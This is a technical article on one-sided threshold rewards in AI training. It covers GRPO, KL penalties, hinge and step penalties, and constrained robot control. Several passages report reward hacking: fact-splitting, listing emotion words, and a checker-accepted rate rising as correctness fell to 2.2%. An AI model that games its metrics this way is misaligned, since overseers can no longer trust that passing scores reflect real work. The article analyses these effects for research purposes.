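# Side effects of one-sided, threshold-based rewards in AI training

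## What a one-sided threshold reward is

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring what it does and making higher-scoring behaviour more likely. A one-sided threshold reward lowers the score when some measure is on the wrong side of a fixed level, but does not raise it when the measure moves further onto the right side. Limits on answer length usually take this form, and so does a suite of tests that a program must pass. Such rewards are common, and their side effects result largely from this shape.

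*ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) aimed to shorten the reasoning that language models write before they answer. The researchers trained models on competition mathematics with a length limit, which was 4,000 tokens in one version (a token is a word or part of one). Their software discarded everything past the limit before checking the answer. A correct answer within the limit scored 1, and anything else scored 0, including a correct answer that arrived at token 4,200.

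A one-sided threshold reward on length does not favour the shorter of two correct answers that both finish within the limit. For example, if the limit allows both, a correct answer of 1,000 tokens and one of 3,900 each score 1. If a model becomes briefer than the limit requires, something else in the training caused it.

### How reinforcement learning changes a policy

Researchers call the system being trained a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action or answer. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes the basic loop. The policy writes answers to a prompt, a scorer rates them, and the training algorithm slightly adjusts the policy's parameters based on the ratings. The scorer may be a plain program or a reward model, which is a network trained to predict the score a person or a checker would give an answer.

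A score alone does not settle whether an answer should become more likely, because that depends on how the alternatives did. So the algorithm subtracts a baseline, often the average score of other answers to the same prompt. The result is the advantage. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and the size sets how hard the push is. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, the advantage of answer *i* is

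A_i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Suppose four answers score 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Adding a constant to every score raises the mean by the same amount and leaves the advantages unchanged, so a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing is equivalent to 0 for passing and −1 for failing. If all four answers score 1, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes this problem. It occurs under the 4,000-token limit if four correct answers are 900, 1,500, 2,800 and 3,900 tokens long, because all four score 1.

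Language-model training usually gives a whole answer one score, and algorithms like GRPO then apply the same advantage to every token in it, as Lambert explains. So an irrelevant habit in a high-scoring answer becomes more likely, along with the steps that made the answer correct.

Many recipes also hold the policy near its starting point. They keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, the reference model, and subtract a KL penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities depart from those of the copy. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, write the quantity to maximise as

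expected reward / c − KL(policy ‖ reference)

The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's outputs, of the log of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. If the reference model gives two answers equal probability, the divergence is about 0.19 when the policy shifts to 80–20 and about 0.64 when it shifts to 99–1. The constant c sets how much reward it takes to justify a given departure from the reference model.

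In current practice, the KL penalty is often weak or missing. *DAPO* dropped it on the grounds that a model learning long reasoning moves far from its starting point anyway. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) kept it but gave it a weight of 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. This matters for threshold rewards because the KL penalty is one of the few influences on behaviour that the reward does not affect.

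### The shapes, with numbers

Take an invented case. A designer wants summaries of a long document to contain at least ten facts from it. Let x be the number of facts and T = 10 the threshold. The shortfall is the distance by which x misses T. A hinge penalty is proportional to the shortfall and vanishes once the summary reaches the threshold:

R(x) = −w · max(0, T − x)

Here w is the penalty weight, the reward lost per missing fact. A step penalty is a fixed loss p for any shortfall, however small:

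R(x) = −p if x < T, and 0 otherwise

Pass/fail grading is the common form of the step. The table compares both with three other shapes, using w = 1 and p = 5.

| Reward | Formula | x = 4 | x = 8 | x = 10 | x = 12 | x = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | −max(0, 10 − x) | −6 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step | −5 if x < 10, else 0 | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear | x − 10 | −6 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
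| Smooth saturating | 10 / (1 + e^(−(x − 10)/2)) | 0.5 | 2.7 | 5.0 | 7.3 | 9.9 |
| Two-sided band, 10 to 14 | −max(0, 10 − x) − max(0, x − 14) | −6 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −6 |

The baseline cancels constants, so only the differences along a row matter. The hinge and linear rewards differ only above ten facts. Going from 12 facts to 20 adds 8 under the linear reward, 2.6 under the saturating one and nothing under the hinge. The saturating reward keeps rising as facts are added, but more and more slowly. Under the band reward, a summary with 20 facts loses as much as one with four. A one-sided threshold does not penalise excess, so a designer who wants to discourage it has to add a penalty to the reward.

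Below the threshold, the hinge and step rewards differ. Improving from 4 facts to 8 raises the hinge reward by 4 but leaves the step reward unchanged. With a step reward, the policy must reach the threshold by chance before it can learn anything about reaching it. Clay and colleagues tested how much this can matter by rewarding models only for producing one exact film quotation. A model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time learned to do so reliably after a plateau of about 40 training steps. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned. They also found that rewards with partial credit can teach behaviour that the starting model almost never shows.

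Practical designs often mix the forms. The length penalty in *DAPO* is zero up to 16,384 tokens, grows linearly to −1 over the next 4,096, and stays there. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training image captioners, puts a hinge inside an exponential, multiplying the reward by exp(−c · max(0, n − n_free)), where n counts hedging phrases and n_free is an allowance of one per 90 words. The allowance lets the penalty discourage systematic hedging without punishing occasional natural uncertainty, as the designers intended.

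The ten-fact rule sets a floor and the token limits set ceilings, but both have the same mathematical form. For a ceiling L, the hinge is −w · max(0, x − L). Substituting y = −x and T = −L gives −w · max(0, T − y), which is the hinge for a floor T. For example, "at most 4,000 tokens" is equivalent to "at least minus 4,000 tokens" once the count is negated. Capping a score at 5 also gives a hinge, since min(r, 5) = 5 − max(0, 5 − r). Its weight is 1, and the baseline removes the constant 5.

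### Why designers choose thresholds

For some goals, reaching an acceptable level is enough. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) draws on Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, in which people pursue one main aim and only need the others to be acceptable. The paper's method chooses a language model's words to maximise one score, such as helpfulness, while keeping others above a floor. To test whether a floor made sense for harmlessness, the researchers generated 20 responses per prompt, scored them with a reward model on a scale from −36 to 0, and had GPT-4 judge which were harmless. Over 90% of the responses scoring −12 or higher were judged harmless. This is decent support for a floor, but a designer who sets one there accepts that nearly one in ten responses above it could be harmful.

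A threshold also limits how much reward an error in the measure can add. Suppose the fact-counter credits a summary with thirty facts that are not there. The linear reward rises by 30. The hinge reward rises by at most the summary's shortfall from the threshold, so a summary with eight real facts, two short of the threshold, gains only 2. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that rewards based on learned scores should also have an upper bound, because very high scores may not reflect the quality of the response. They prefer a smooth saturating curve to a hard cap. Neither kind of bound corrects the error, and with a step penalty, an error that lifts a failing output just over the threshold still removes the whole penalty.

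These rewards are also cheap, since a program can compare a final answer with the known one or run code against test cases for very little money. DeepSeek chose such checks for the reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-R1* because its researchers had seen policies exploit neural reward models in large-scale training, and because retraining those models takes substantial computing power. Hou and colleagues likewise valued their clipped reward because it needed no tuning. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, add that each extra component of a reward gives a policy one more thing to exploit, which favours a single sparse check. DeepSeek had earlier gone further in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), calling rule-based validation "resistant to manipulation or exploitation", which now looks too strong as a general claim.

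### Three side effects

Three very different summaries could all receive the full reward under the ten-fact rule. The first stops at ten good facts, although the document has thirty worth knowing. The second reaches ten only by splitting one sentence about a date into four facts. The third has ten sound facts in an order that is hard to follow.

Stopping at ten is an example of threshold-hugging, which means settling at or just beyond the threshold because going further earns nothing and has some downside. It can be exactly what the designer asked for. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies maximising reward while keeping a cost at or below a limit d, and proves that when the limit is active at the optimum, every optimal policy has a cost of exactly d. Intuitively, a policy below the limit has slack, the gap between its cost and the threshold it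 has already met, and a small change can often turn that slack into reward. Hugging is a fault when the designer was counting on a margin, or picked a number as a stand-in for "as much as possible".

Cutting up the sentence about the date is an example of metric gaming, which means raising the measured number without achieving what the designer meant it to measure. Most of the literature calls this reward hacking. Joar Skalse and colleagues defined it formally as a relation between a proxy reward and a true one, and *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) adopts their definition. Gaming is possible when some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward. It does not require a threshold. In *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), a study of emotion recognition, the metric disregarded synonyms, so a model could improve its chance of a match by listing many emotion words without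 penalty. A threshold removes the reward for gaming beyond it but not the reward for gaming up to it, which can be large. In one experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), training raised the share of answers that a checker accepted from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. More than half of the accepted answers were already wrong before this training, so the experiment is better evidence of how training amplifies an exploit than of how often a policy would discover one unaided.

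The unreadable summary is a case of neglect. Its ten facts are genuine and the count is accurate, but readability is an unmeasured outcome, something the designer cares about but the reward leaves out. Neglect does not require an exploit. DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero with rewards for correct answers and for a required format, and its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Mistral AI's *Magistral* (2025) describes mixtures of English, Chinese and Russian words after similar training on mathematics and code. These models did not fool the checker by mixing languages. Mixing them may even have helped a little, since DeepSeek's model performed slightly worse once the company added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. Part of Mistral's remedy was an extra 0.1 of reward when the problem, the reasoning and the answer were all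 in one language.

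## What the shape of the reward predicts

Take a coding system that writes tests along with its programs. Its designer wants the tests to run at least T = 80 percent of each program's lines, and x is the percentage they actually run. Raising x by one unit costs c = 1 in other rewards, because longer answers score worse. With a hinge penalty of weight w, the total to maximise is

−w · max(0, 80 − x) − x

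Each additional unit of x incurs a penalty of 1, and below 80 it also reduces the shortfall penalty by w. With w = 3, the total rises by 2 per unit up to 80 and falls by 1 per unit after it, so the optimum is exactly 80. The optimum is the same for any w above 1, so doubling the weight increases the penalty for a shortfall but adds no margin above the threshold.

With w = 0.5, each unit loses more reward than it saves in penalty, so the optimum is 0. Reaching the threshold would lose 80 to avoid a penalty of 40. A designer who finds a system ignoring a limit may therefore have set the penalty too low, in which case more training will not help.

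If the shortfall is squared, the penalty is (w/2)(80 − x)² below the threshold and zero above it. Increasing x then reduces the penalty at a rate of w(80 − x), which shrinks as x approaches 80. The optimum is where this rate equals the marginal cost c, which leaves a shortfall of c/w. With w = 0.5, the shortfall is 2 and x is 78. The same weight had no effect in the hinge, but here it brings the system close to the threshold. No finite weight eliminates the shortfall, and even w = 5 leaves 0.2.

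### Noise and safety margins

Measurements usually vary. Suppose the measured value is x plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 5, and the system controls only x. Under the hinge, an extra unit of x now saves w only on the occasions when the measurement would have fallen short. Its expected saving is w times the probability of a shortfall, and at the optimum this equals the cost:

P(shortfall) = c / w

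With w = 3, the best policy falls short one time in three, which puts x at about 82. With w = 20, it falls short one time in twenty, and x is about 88. With w = 1.25, it falls short four times in five, and x is about 76, so the policy lands below the threshold on average. Operations researchers use the same rule in the newsvendor problem, where a seller decides how much stock to buy by weighing the cost of running out against the cost of unsold stock.

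| Penalty | Best x without noise | Best x with noise | Measurements below 80, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge, w = 0.5 | 0 | 0 | nearly all |
| Hinge, w = 1.25 | 80 | 76 | 80% |
| Hinge, w = 3 | 80 | 82 | 33% |
| Hinge, w = 20 | 80 | 88 | 5% |
| Squared, w = 0.5 | 78 | 80 | 50% |
| Step of 100 | 80 | 90 | 2% |

A designer who chooses a hinge weight therefore also chooses a failure rate, even without calculating it. The margin also depends on the noise. If the standard deviation doubles to 10, the optimum for w = 20 moves from 88 to about 96.

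Noise also lowers the best total a system can reach, from −80 to about −85.5 when w = 3. If the noise comes from the system's own inconsistency, the system can recover up to 5.5 by becoming more consistent, so the hinge favours steady performance. A step penalty can instead favour erratic performance when a system is far below the threshold. A system that averages 60 almost never passes if its standard deviation is 5, but passes about 16% of the time if its standard deviation is 20.

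### Why a step penalty can fail to teach

In the example, a step penalty of 100 gives the widest margin in the table because a near miss is penalized as much as a complete failure. But this penalty is barely large enough to discourage giving up. Holding x at 90 loses about 92, including the effect of occasional failures, while giving up loses 100. With a penalty of 90, giving up is the better choice.

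These figures describe the best value of x overall, but a training algorithm makes small adjustments from the current value. At x = 60, adding one unit raises the expected reward by only about 0.003 through the higher chance of passing, while the unit itself lowers the reward by 1. Training therefore pushes x down, and this remains true up to about x = 70. Under the hinge with w = 3, each unit added at x = 60 instead raises the reward by 2.

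In *Zero Collapse*, Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026) studied a reward of this kind in a simulated auction against a rival that always bid 5. A losing bid earned nothing, and a winning bid earned the item's value minus the bid, so reward jumped at the threshold and then fell as bids rose. The policy started at an average bid of 10, so it was already winning. The researchers trained it with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, and at the lowest of three learning rates, all three runs improved briefly and then collapsed to near-zero reward. With an actor-critic method, which also learns to predict future reward, all three runs at one setting improved before collapsing and never recovered.

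The best bid was just above 5, so successful learning moved the policy towards that threshold. An update that was slightly too large then put most of its bids below 5, so nearly every sample scored zero. In plain REINFORCE, a batch of zeros produces no update. Limiting the size of updates kept REINFORCE at high reward in every setting that Kumar and colleagues tried, though some actor-critic runs still collapsed. The networks were tiny and each setting had three runs, so the experiment illustrates the mechanism but is weaker evidence of how common the problem is. It suggests that threshold-hugging and step penalties combine badly, because a policy close to the threshold can lose most of its learning signal in one bad update.

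### What decides behaviour beyond the threshold

Beyond the threshold the reward is flat, so it cannot decide between one passing output and another. If training includes a KL penalty, there is an exact answer to what does. The objective is the one given earlier, rescaled and with β in place of the constant c, which here stands for the cost of a unit of x:

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

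where π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model and the sums run over all possible outputs y. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the optimum. It differentiates with respect to π(y), adds a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to 1, and sets the result to zero:

r(y) − β (log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

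Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. If two outputs have the same reward, the exponential factor is the same for both and cancels when one probability is divided by the other. Their ratio is the one they had in the reference model. If the reference model wrote terse passing programs three times as often as clear ones, the optimal policy does too.

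A model can keep favoring the response it originally preferred even when the reward favors another. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a political question with a left-leaning response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the neutral response at 2 and the left-leaning one at 1. With β = 1, the optimal policy still gives the left-leaning response 77% of the time. Wang and colleagues therefore prefer a two-level threshold reward that exaggerates the difference. If both responses scored the same, the split would stay at 90–10.

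This can make an unmeasured outcome worse without any metric gaming. Suppose 20% of a reference model's programs pass their tests. Of the passing programs, 30% are well documented, compared with 60% of the failing ones, perhaps because the model adds the most comments where it has difficulty. Overall, 54% are well documented. Training with a reward of 1 for passing, 0 for failing and β = 0.5 multiplies each passing program's probability by e², or about 7.4, relative to each failing one. The pass rate rises to about 65%, and the share of well-documented programs falls to about 41%. The share falls because passing programs, which are still well documented only 30% of the time, now make up more of the output.

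*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version. At the optimum, the change in the average of any other outcome equals that outcome's covariance with the weight exp(r/β)/Z under the reference model. In the example, the weight is 3.24 for a passing program and 0.44 for a failing one, and the covariance is about −0.13, which equals the fall in the documentation rate from 54% to 41%. Leaving an outcome out of the reward can also be harmless or even helpful. If the documentation rates for passing and failing programs were swapped, training would raise the overall rate from 36% to 49%.

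A designer can estimate this covariance before training by sampling the reference model. The estimate is for the optimum, though, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that GRPO and the older algorithm PPO fell well short of the optimum on safety and summarisation tasks. The estimate therefore seems more reliable for the direction of the change than for its size.

Pass/fail grading also limits this kind of damage. As β shrinks, the pass rate approaches 100% and the documentation rate falls toward 30% but no lower, because every passing program gets the same reward. A reward that kept rising past the threshold would favor some passing programs over others, and could push the documentation rate below 30%.

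Much of this depends on the KL penalty, which is often weak or missing. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward itself pushes a policy towards a few outcomes, and that the KL penalty only counteracts this push. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches a related result for training with a checker that makes mistakes: the share of wrong answers settles at an intermediate level with a KL penalty, but goes to 0 or 1 without one. A very weak penalty is not much better, since the share can still settle close to 1. If a recipe drops the penalty, as *DAPO* did, there is no KL term to help keep two equally rewarded ways of writing a program in use, and chance in sampling may determine which one survives.

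### Small rewards take up the slack

A small competing reward is often enough to change behaviour beyond the threshold. In the testing example without noise, the optimum is 80 whether the penalty per unit of x is 1 or 0.01. The smaller penalty only brings the system down to the threshold more slowly. Noise weakens this effect, so with w = 3 and a penalty of 0.01, the best x is about 94.

Under a KL penalty, the effect of a competing reward depends on its size relative to β. Suppose an undocumented program gets a bonus of 0.2 for being short. Among passing programs, the odds of good documentation shrink by a factor of exp(−0.2/β). With β = 0.5, the documented share falls from 30% to 22%. With β = 0.05, it falls below 1%. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) studies a less common penalty that takes the KL divergence in the opposite direction. Under that penalty, a strategy that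 starts at 20% is certain to reach 99% once its reward exceeds every alternative's by 80β. Under the ordinary penalty, an advantage of about 6β is enough.

GRPO can make small rewards matter even more because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of scores in its group. If a policy passes 95% of the time, about 66% of groups of eight contain no failures (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). With pass/fail grading alone, every advantage in these groups is zero, so the policy learns nothing from them. Suppose a brevity bonus of up to 0.01 is added, where a pass scores 1. Four passing answers with bonuses of 0.01, 0.01, 0 and 0 have a mean bonus of 0.005 and a standard deviation of 0.005, so their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as for two passes and two failures without the bonus. A trivial bonus can therefore drive full-strength updates in about two-thirds of groups.

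Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe the same loss of scale in *GDPO*, using two pass/fail rewards and two answers per prompt. Whether the answers' total scores are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2, their advantages are about −0.71 and +0.71. Their method normalises each reward separately, then applies the designer's weights. They also found that when one goal is much easier than another, models often concentrate on the easy one whatever the weights are. To address this, they recommend a gate, which counts one reward only when another measure has reached its threshold. In the example, brevity would earn nothing until the program passed. A gate would not protect documentation, however, because the brevity bonus would still apply to every passing program.

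Scores of 1 and 2 act like 0 and 1 because the baseline cancels any constant added to every score, and the equivalence also holds beyond GRPO. A policy-gradient update weights the gradient of each output's log-probability by its score. The unweighted gradient averages to zero over the policy's own outputs because their probabilities always sum to 1, so adding a constant to every score does not change the update on average. The KL optimum also stays the same, because the constant multiplies every exponential factor and Z equally.

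Without a baseline, rewarding passes and penalising failures can still have different effects in a particular batch. Scores of 1 and 0 give no update when every output fails, while scores of 0 and −1 give none when every output passes. The equivalence also assumes that the same constant is added to every output's score. This assumption fails when a penalty accumulates over steps and the policy controls the number of steps.

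### Two theories of unmeasured outcomes

Economists have studied a similar problem in pay. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) discuss proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

One of Holmstrom and Milgrom's models concerns a home contractor who divides his time between a measured activity, such as finishing on time, and an unmeasured one, such as care over details. How hard he finds the work depends only on his total hours, and he is happy to work up to a certain amount, say 10 hours, without extra pay. If his pay rises even slightly with measured performance, he spends all his time on the measured activity, because an hour there is worth more to him than an hour on details. If his wage is fixed, he does not mind how he divides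 the 10 hours, and the model assumes that he follows the client's wishes. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when the job is worthless without care over details, the best linear contract is a fixed wage.

They did not analyse a threshold here, but the reasoning extends to one. Suppose the contractor earns a bonus for reaching a set level of measured performance and nothing for exceeding it. If reaching that level takes 6 hours, he can spend the other 4 on details at no loss. If it takes 12 hours and the bonus is worth the extra work, he again spends no time on the details. So a threshold that is not too demanding can combine some incentive on the measured task with the freedom of a fixed wage.

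This benefit is fragile. If the measurement is noisy, as the test coverage was, an extra hour on the measured activity always slightly raises the chance of a bonus, and in this model even a small increase leads the contractor to spend all 10 hours on it. The model also relies on the contractor's goodwill when his pay is the same either way. A trained policy has no obvious equivalent of this goodwill. The closest is the reference model's behavior, which the KL penalty preserves whether or not the designer wants it.

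*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) connects this economic work to the design of AI rewards. The best-known formal result on the AI side comes from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), in which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a world with limited resources and several attributes that people value, and a robot whose reward depends on only some of those attributes. They prove that if the reward always rises with the attributes it includes, and the robot's optimisation settles at some state, then every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the resources to raise one that earns reward, so it would not yet be at its optimum.

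That argument fails when the reward has a threshold, because raising the rewarded attribute past it earns nothing more. In one of their examples, a recommendation service has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Its total value is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best possible total is 20, with each attribute at 5. Suppose, to add some numbers, that the service starts at 2, 2, 6 and 6, a total of 16, and that no attribute can go below 0. Maximising only revenue and engagement quality raises each to about 7.1 and lowers the other two to 0, so the total falls to 14.1.

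If the reward sets a floor of 5 for both revenue and engagement quality instead of maximising them, meeting the floors uses 50 of the available 100. Diversity and well-being then need only fall from 6 to 5, and the total can reach 20. With floors of 7, only 2 of the 100 would be left, so diversity and well-being could be at most 1 each, and the total would be 16, no better than at the start. A designer who cannot measure diversity or well-being has no obvious way to know that 5 is a good floor and 7 is not.

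Even with good floors, the threshold only removes the reason to sacrifice diversity and well-being, and the reward does not hold them at 5. If the service also earns a tiny reward for every additional unit of revenue, the original argument applies again and both go to zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that optimising an incomplete reward can eventually make the outcome arbitrarily bad. The main condition is, roughly, that going far enough in any direction leads to a world that is either infeasible or undesirable. The result also requires that some attribute the reward omits can fall low enough. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects that such attributes may have a minimum level that prevents the harm. He gives an example with two goods, x and y, where 2^x + 2^y cannot exceed 20 and neither good can go below 0. Maximising x alone ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0, which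 is better than starting with 2 of each but worse than starting with 3 of each. Neth adds that the main condition seems too restrictive because it excludes any view on which there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth proposes a simpler condition, Actual Balance. It holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every feasible world in which it hit that minimum would be worse than the present one. Maximising the incomplete reward then eventually does more harm than doing nothing. This looks like the more useful test, since a designer can apply it to one attribute at a time without knowing the whole utility function. Neth also suggests stopping the optimisation when things start to get worse, which requires someone to notice. A threshold stops the pressure automatically, but at a level someone chose in advance, and things may have started to get worse well before that.

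### Signs to look for in a trained system

The most visible sign is bunching, a pile-up of outputs at or just beyond the threshold, or just below it if the threshold is an upper limit. Bunching suggests that something also discourages outputs from clearing the threshold by a wide margin. If a pass/fail reward and a KL penalty were the only influences, the outputs that pass would keep the relative frequencies they had in the reference model. Comparing the two models' passing outputs therefore shows whether there is another influence. Retraining with a different threshold is a stronger test, because a pile-up caused by the threshold should move with it.

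The shortfall rate, the share of outputs that miss the threshold, can be used to roughly estimate c, the reward given up elsewhere for each additional unit of the metric. Under a hinge penalty with weight w, the noise formula implies that c is about w times the shortfall rate. With w = 20 and a 10% shortfall rate, c would be about 2, assuming that training has come close to the optimum. If nearly every output misses by a wide margin, the penalty may be too small or, with a step penalty, the policy may never have reached the threshold. Raising a hinge weight above c fixes the first problem. A larger step penalty may not fix the second, because a policy that never passes gets the same penalty for every output. A low shortfall rate doesn't establish that outputs have really improved, because gaming the metric also lowers it.

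Drift in unmeasured outcomes is harder to see because someone has to measure them separately, before and after training. It helps to split the results by whether the output passed. In the documentation example, the overall rate falls from 54% to 41% while the rate among passing programs stays at 30%, so the whole change comes from the higher pass rate. If the rate among passing programs had also dropped, say to 22%, the likely explanation would be a competing reward, such as the brevity bonus, or random drift where the KL penalty is weak. Removing the bonus could then bring the rate back to 30%, but a designer who wants more than 30% of passing programs to be well documented has to reward documentation or change the starting model.

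## Limits on danger and motion in robot control

Instead of guessing a penalty weight, robotics researchers often state the limit directly and let training find the weight. The standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process. At each step a robot observes its state and chooses an action, and the environment returns a reward and a cost, for example 1 for each step in a dangerous area. Later rewards and costs usually count for slightly less than immediate ones. If J_r is a policy's expected total reward and J_c its expected total cost, the problem is to

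maximise J_r subject to J_c ≤ d

where d is the limit, or cost budget. A policy gets no credit for staying further below d, so this is a one-sided threshold on cost.

### A penalty weight that adjusts itself

The usual method attaches a weight λ, the Lagrange multiplier, to the cost. Training maximises

J_r − λ (J_c − d)

and the algorithm regularly updates the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + α (J_c − d))

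Here α is a step size. The weight λ rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below, but never drops below zero. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned penalty for violating the constraint.

An imaginary robot can finish its deliveries faster by taking dangerous shortcuts. At an expected cost of C, it can earn a reward of at most 2C − C²/100, which peaks at C = 100. The limit on expected cost is 25. For a given λ, the best policy has an expected cost of 50(2 − λ), or zero if λ is above 2. The table shows the cost in each round if λ starts at 0 and the policy adapts fully between updates to λ.

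| Step size α | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 62.5 | 43.8 | 34.4 | 29.7 | 27.3 |
| 0.04 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

With the smaller step, λ settles at 1.5 and the cost at 25, but with the larger step the cost alternates between 0 and 50 indefinitely. The average cost is still 25, but half of the policies have a cost of twice the limit, and the final policy depends on when training stops.

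The limit matters only when the algorithm updates λ. Between updates, this penalty has no threshold, and the policy loses λ for every unit of cost, including the first. This makes λ harder to get right than the weight of a hinge. A hinge on expected cost would keep this robot's cost at 25 with any weight above 1.5, whereas a multiplier of 1.4 gives a cost of 30 and one of 1.6 gives 20.

In real training the policy also takes time to respond to a new λ, which makes overshooting more likely. To reduce overshooting, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed in 2020 that λ also respond to the size of the current violation and to how fast it is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. The paper reports less oscillation than with either earlier method, though only in simulation.

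Much of this work uses Safety Gym, a collection of simulated tasks that Ray, Achiam and Amodei released in 2019. In these tasks, robots pursue a goal and receive penalties for unsafe behaviour. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Safety Gym and the later Safety-Gymnasium popularised PPO-Lagrangian, which combines the PPO algorithm with a multiplier, as a standard baseline.

### Why the best permitted policy uses the whole budget

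The invented robot ends at exactly 25 because a little more danger always earns it a little more reward. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* contains the general theorem mentioned earlier, that every optimal permitted policy has a cost exactly at the limit (J_c = d). The theorem holds when at least one policy meets the limit but every policy that maximises reward without regard to cost exceeds it.

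The proof mixes two policies. Suppose someone claims that the best permitted policy has a cost of only 15. In the example, this policy earns a reward of 27.75, while the best unrestricted policy has a cost of 100 and earns 100. Using the unrestricted policy in 2 of every 17 episodes and the cautious one in the other 15 gives an average cost of (2 × 100 + 15 × 15)/17 = 25, which meets the limit. The average reward is 36.25, which is more than 27.75, so the cautious policy was not the best. The same construction works for any policy whose cost is below the limit, because a small enough share of the unrestricted policy always keeps the average cost within the limit.

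The formal version describes a policy by its occupancy measure, the share of discounted time it spends on each combination of state and action. Any weighted average of two policies' occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of a third policy, so mixing two policies doesn't require a coin toss before each episode. Expected reward and cost are both linear in these shares. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions and considers every policy whose choices depend only on the current state. The conclusion applies to a neural network only if the network can represent one of the optimal policies.

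The limit affects the robot's behavior only if the most rewarding unrestricted policy would exceed it. If that policy has a cost of only 10 under a limit of 25, the robot would gain no reward by using the other 15.

The paper treats unused budget as missed reward. Its method, BSPG, splits each update into two parts. One raises reward while leaving cost roughly unchanged. The other moves cost towards the limit d, down if the policy is above it and up if it is below, which makes the limit a target. In the case where the best policy costs 10, the second part would still push the robot towards a cost of 25, and the paper's convergence proof, which assumes exact gradients, does not require the added danger to increase reward. The paper acknowledges that a policy below the limit can gain reward by using more of its budget only where reward and cost rise together.

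### Final costs in simulated navigation

The paper compared BSPG with two earlier methods, CRPO and ESPO, on one Safety-Gymnasium task, PointGoal1, in which a simple robot drives to a goal among hazards. CRPO increases reward while the policy meets the cost limit and reduces cost while it does not. ESPO chooses its updates based on whether increasing reward conflicts with reducing cost. BSPG earned the most reward and kept its cost near the limit, while both baselines settled well below it. The paper plots these results without listing final values, and a single task cannot show how well they generalize.

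CRPO's final cost is sometimes above the limit. In *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization*, Ma, Ji and Gao (2024) ran CRPO on PointGoal1 with the same software library and a limit of 25, and its final cost averaged 29.9. They compared five methods on four tasks, training each five times. Their own method, ACPO, alternates between raising reward within a cost budget and cutting cost without losing reward. Of the others, CPO solves a small constrained problem at each update, and IPO adds a penalty that grows without bound as the cost approaches the limit from below. The table gives each method's average final cost, with its reward in brackets.

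| Method | CarGoal1 | CarCircle1 | PointGoal1 | PointCircle1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 21.0 (20.7) | 151.6 (13.1) | 33.5 (23.3) | 92.0 (24.8) |
| IPO | 27.5 (25.5) | 26.8 (13.9) | 27.9 (20.8) | 6.2 (31.5) |
| CPO | 27.7 (19.8) | 35.1 (13.8) | 26.4 (17.2) | 12.9 (32.7) |
| CRPO | 30.4 (22.6) | 33.2 (13.4) | 29.9 (17.8) | 109.1 (32.8) |
| ACPO | 26.9 (26.5) | 24.3 (14.0) | 26.7 (22.4) | 1.1 (27.1) |

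The four older methods finish above the limit in 13 of their 16 results. Seven of those are between 26 and 31, which looks like threshold-hugging with a small overshoot. The other six exceed the limit by more, and the three worst varied enormously between runs. So the theorem describes where the optimum lies, but it predicts poorly where a particular training run will stop.

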